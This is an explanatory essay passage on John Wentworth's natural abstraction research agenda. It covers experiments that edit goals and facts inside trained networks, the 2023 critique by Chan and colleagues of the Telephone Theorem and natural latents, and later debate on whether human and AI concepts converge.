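### Edits to real networks

Nobody has retargeted an AI in Wentworth's full sense. To replace the goal of a search process, engineers would first have to recognise the process. *Searching for Search* points out that we have little idea which algorithms networks learn, and that we don't even know what counts as search beyond textbook examples.

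Researchers have made smaller edits. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal brought up ROME, a technique that changes single facts in a language model. It can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and answer related questions accordingly, while altering only a small part of the network. A fact is much easier to edit than a goal, though, and the commenter left open whether a search could be changed the same way.

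An experiment by Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues in 2023 came closer. They studied a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to some cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When it was placed elsewhere afterwards, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels, or sets of internal signals, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing these signals, they could draw the mouse towards places without cheese.

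A goal inside a trained network can be edited, even when nobody designed it to be. But the researchers gained only partial control. The network stored the cheese's location in several places, and it still tended to head for the corner. Even a network that only solves mazes showed a small version of the messiness that the island commenter expected.

Language models show something more like planning. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" to complete as a rhyming couplet. Signals for "rabbit" were active inside the model before it began the second line, which it ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those signals, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added signals for "green", it wrote a different line that led naturally to "green".

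The model wrote a different line leading up to the new last word, as a retargetable search should. But the edit lasted for only one line of verse, and it changed only a subgoal. It didn't change whatever made the model write a couplet when asked, which is closer to Wentworth's outermost call.

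## A theory of abstraction as a research tool: the 2023 critique and the replies

To train or edit an AI's goals, we need to know which concepts it is using, and nobody has a reliable way to tell. Wentworth hopes that a mathematical theory of abstraction would help with this and with much else in alignment research. In 2023, Chan and colleagues found that hope plausible and were glad that someone was working on it, but they doubted that Wentworth's theorems were the best way to get the benefits.

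### What survives a long chain

The Telephone Theorem, an early result of the agenda, is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is two yes-or-no answers. Every player repeats the first answer perfectly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. After 20 players, the first answer is intact, but the second matches the original only 50.6 percent of the time.

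The theorem covers any chain in which each step depends only on the step before. Information about the start can't increase along such a chain, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each step retains practically all the information about the start that the previous step had. In the long run, information is either conserved, like the energy of a gas, or lost.

The surviving information isn't necessarily a short summary. If the players made no mistakes, the whole message would survive, however long it was. Wentworth once called it "basically proven" that a much smaller summary captures whatever matters far away. Chan and colleagues objected that the theorem doesn't address the summary's size, and he conceded that he had been a bit overexcited.

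### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth's more recent work is about natural latents. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes, without observing the quantity directly. For example, you can't see how a loaded die is biased, but you can infer it from the rolls. If you roll the die 1,000 times and split the rolls into two batches of 500, the bias is very nearly a natural latent, because it meets two conditions:

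- **Mediation.** Once you know the bias, the first batch tells you nothing more about the second.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out the bias from either batch alone.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must satisfy mediation, meaning that it accounts for everything the two parts have in common. They prove that Alice can be certain her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever such variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could then, in principle, calculate hers.

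Intuitively, if you can work out Alice's variable from either part alone, it is something the parts share, so Bob's variable must contain it. The converse holds because Bob could use a complete description of either part as his latent variable. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so you must be able to calculate her variable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for error, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can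 also tell which side came up more often in the first batch, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

This is a precise result about translating between minds, which the agenda previously lacked. But it doesn't show that a good natural latent exists for any given part of the world, or that Bob will represent it separately from everything else he knows. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition, which they don't prove, is that systems with limited capacity will favour natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts share.

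### Four possible uses

The theory might help us find out whether AIs share our concepts. If they do, researchers can concentrate on locating the right concept inside an AI. If they don't, it may be better to train AIs to use human concepts. Wentworth originally wanted the theorems to test this. To work out by brute force what you can learn about one end of a chair from the other, you would have to consider every combination of states of the wood. With 100 small patches and ten possible states for each, that makes 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. He hoped that looking for conserved quantities would be far easier.

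Chan and colleagues agreed that the question was crucial. But they pointed out that almost two years after announcing the project, Wentworth had published no major experiment, while ordinary interpretability research was already producing evidence. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits. He said that for the details he was still unsure about, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing.

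Later events mostly support the reviewers. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months building an image editor meant to let people change natural latents inside an image-generating network. They hoped the edits would feel like natural changes to things in the picture. The editor didn't work very well, and they decided the project had been a major mistake because it taught them so little. Much of the evidence on convergence has come from other researchers, including Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, which Wentworth and Lorell cite.

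A theory of abstraction might also help define agents and their values, since people value high-level things like trees. The reviewers found it very plausible that such definitions need an account of abstraction, but they weren't sure that the account had to come first. Mathematicians use measure theory to make probability rigorous, but you can calculate the odds of a poker hand without knowing any measure theory. Wentworth answered that people see the need for a theory of abstraction only after they have repeatedly tried and failed to solve these problems without one. That may be true, but it is hard to check for anyone who hasn't made those attempts.

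The reviewers were more sceptical that the theory would help researchers judge definitions of terms like "agency" and "modularity". *The Plan − 2023 Version* gives an example of how much a definition can matter. Engineers want to ensure that radio signals leaking from a device reveal nothing about its internal signals, so they require zero correlation between the two. But if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal is its square, the correlation is zero even though a leaked 0 means the internal signal must be 0. The engineers should have required zero *mutual information*, which captures every kind of statistical dependence.

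Wentworth wants definitions in alignment that are as robust as this one. Chan and colleagues thought he was unlikely to get them from a theory of abstraction, though the attempt might still be worthwhile. Agency and modularity seem more like mathematical concepts than physical ones such as "tree", and the theory was built for physical ones. Wentworth thought success was more likely than they did, but said he didn't expect his reasons to be clear to other people.

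The last use is interpretability, which Wentworth needs for retargeting an AI's search. He thinks researchers have to understand what kinds of structure exist in the world before they can recognise them in a network. The reviewers agreed that interpretability must connect a network's internal signals to real things, but they thought researchers were already doing this. We usually understand a network's inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, so we can test a guess about an internal signal by tracing how the network computes it from those inputs.

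Wentworth replied that a neural network is already a fully specified circuit with inputs we understand, so if that were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. Tracing had worked for small circuits, such as those that detect edges, but failed in the later layers of vision networks. One reviewer accepted this but still wasn't sure how he would use a theory of abstraction on an actual network. Since then, interpretability research has moved well beyond edge detectors without such a theory, as the experiment on Claude's planned rhymes shows.

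### Where the theorems fall short

Bob's latent variable might determine Alice's without giving her any usable way to translate it. Chan and colleagues raise this problem using one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. For example, the product of two primes that are each a thousand digits long contains all the information needed to determine them, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from it. Similarly, an AI could contain a complete account of what people value in a form that no interpretability tool could decode.

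Wentworth fully agreed and said that representation had become his main focus. Nearly three years later, the 2025 edition of *The Plan* still listed representation as an open problem. Real networks often store concepts in forms that researchers can find, such as a direction in the combined activity of many neurons. That is encouraging, but the theorems don't explain why it happens.

The theorems also depend on how you divide up the world. Suppose two particles are either both at position +1 or both at −1, with equal chance. If you know where one is, you know where the other is, so their positions share one bit of information. You can also describe the same particles by their midpoint and the difference between their positions. The midpoint is +1 or −1 and the difference is always 0, so knowing one gives you no information about the other. Physicists use both descriptions, but the variables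 share information only in the first.

Wentworth replied that the world strongly favours one way of dividing it up. Physical influences are local, so the natural parts are patches of space and time, and a variable that blends five distant patches makes no sense. You can describe the inside of each patch however you like without affecting what it shares with the others. A physicist who commented on the critique works on a similar problem in quantum mechanics and also relies on locality to choose the variables.

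One of the reviewers remained doubtful, because it seems reasonable to describe a large cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, even though each of these quantities depends on all the particles. The 2025 theorem doesn't resolve this doubt, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. That assumption is reasonable for chunks of gas, but it is harder to say what the parts should be for a language model, which learns from text.

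The remaining gap is that the Telephone Theorem describes only the information left in the limit of infinite distance, and almost everything people care about is gone by then. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise has completely erased it. In the whispering game, the third player's version of the second answer is still right about 76 percent of the time, which could be very useful, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Chan and colleagues also wanted to know whether the world has distinct levels of abstraction at finite distances or whether the levels blend gradually into each other.

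Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, made a similar complaint in his own 2023 review. He had pursued much the same goal himself, but he found Wentworth's technical results "oversold and underwhelming". He objected that the Telephone Theorem applies only in the infinite case, and that its conclusion isn't the limit of anything sensible about finite cases. By contrast, the rule that a coin's share of heads approaches its bias has a useful finite version, because you can calculate how far off the share is likely to be for any number of flips. Soares said he would have been more impressed if Wentworth could show how concepts like "tree" or "window" relate to conserved quantities in messy, finite situations. He also worried that one proposal was circular, since it seemed to define "window" as whatever you could work out about a window from other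 windows.

Wentworth agreed that the finite case was the right one to study and told Soares that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty" of extending his results to it. He has made real progress on this with natural latents, his answer to the problem. The coin example gives a definite bound after 2,000 flips, without an infinite limit, but nobody has produced a comparable bound for a tree.

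The two reviews also suggested that Wentworth's informal style made his results look stronger than they were. The Telephone Theorem had been public for about a year and a half before Chan and colleagues wrote out the first full proof, and Wentworth told them that another of his published theorems might be wrong. He defended the style by arguing that it is wasteful to formalise an idea before you know the right setting for it. He has a point, since he and Lorell soon moved on to natural latents, which needed new proofs. But readers could not easily tell which of his claims had been proved and which he only hoped were true.

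One of the three reviewers later stood by the critique's objections but was less sure that it had been useful. The reviewer regretted not making the main disagreement clearer. In the comments the two sides had seemed to agree on most points, yet Wentworth's writing was still "wildly more optimistic" than the reviewer's view. By then people were discussing natural abstractions much less, which the reviewer guessed was partly because Wentworth was writing less about them and partly because other kinds of safety research had taken off.

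### The theorem Wentworth hopes for

Natural latents describe patterns in the world, but Wentworth also wants to know how those patterns end up inside a trained network. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he hopes the two lines of research will meet in a "grand theorem", which would show that certain structures in trained or evolved systems come to match natural abstractions in their surroundings. Researchers would then know which parts of a network to examine and what each part represents. The theorem would also cover brains, so it would connect the network's concepts to ours. If AIs turn out to contain a general-purpose search, the theorem would remove the main obstacle to retargeting that search.

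It could also lead to an instrument that Wentworth calls a pragmascope. You would train a network on an environment, look at the structures the theorem picks out, and translate them into a form people can read. If the environment were a simulated pond, the instrument might show bacteria and ripples but no arbitrary collections of molecules. Wentworth thinks this could do for philosophy what good measuring instruments have done for the sciences.

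Nobody has such a theorem, and the 2025 edition of *The Plan* describes the half of the problem about networks as wide open. Even the half about the world is far from finished. We might use natural latents to identify pressure, volume and temperature as the variables that belong in a law about gases, but we would still have to find the law that relates them.

Wentworth also wants to know why so many technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to flow charts, consist of boxes joined by lines. He wonders whether this format suits natural abstractions in general. A commenter proposed the simpler explanation that people can't follow many interactions at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to understand. If so, these diagrams are popular because of the limits of human minds, and a larger mind might have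 no use for them.

For the network half, Wentworth expects to need something like singular learning theory, a mathematical account of which solutions a learning system tends to settle on. Another commenter objected that the basic version of this theory assumes a learner that tries every possible solution, whereas real networks improve by small steps. By the commenter's rough estimate, the time needed to find a solution grows exponentially with the size of the largest piece that must be complete before it helps at all. A network could learn a solution with 1,000 parts by building it from useful pieces of 50, but it would practically never succeed if none of the parts helped until all 1,000 were right. What a network learns therefore depends on the steps available to it as well as on the world, and the grand theorem would have to account for both to show that different minds end up with the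 same concepts.

### Would convergence make alignment tractable?

Margot Stakenborg, whose February 2026 essay argued that networks are converging on the world as humans record it, accepts the mathematics of natural latents but rejects the further assumption that the important features of reality are natural latents which any capable mind would find. She argues that even the textbook derivation of temperature from the motion of molecules depends on someone choosing which details to ignore. Physics also uses different theories at different scales, and they don't always fit together smoothly. Training an AI on data from every scale might therefore produce a patchwork of concepts rather than a single shared picture.

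She expects that a network trained only on quantum simulations or protein folding could develop concepts with no human counterpart. Because this is a prediction rather than an experimental result, it doesn't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis. But it shows a limit of the theorem about Alice and Bob, which requires them to make the same predictions about the same two parts of the world. If an AI learns from measurements that people never make, the theorem doesn't apply to the concepts it forms from them.

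Stakenborg concludes that today's overlap between human and AI concepts is useful for alignment but might not last if companies changed how they train AIs. An AI doctor would still have to predict what its patients say and do, so it would probably share our concept of a patient. But it might choose their treatment using concepts about proteins that no human doctor could understand.
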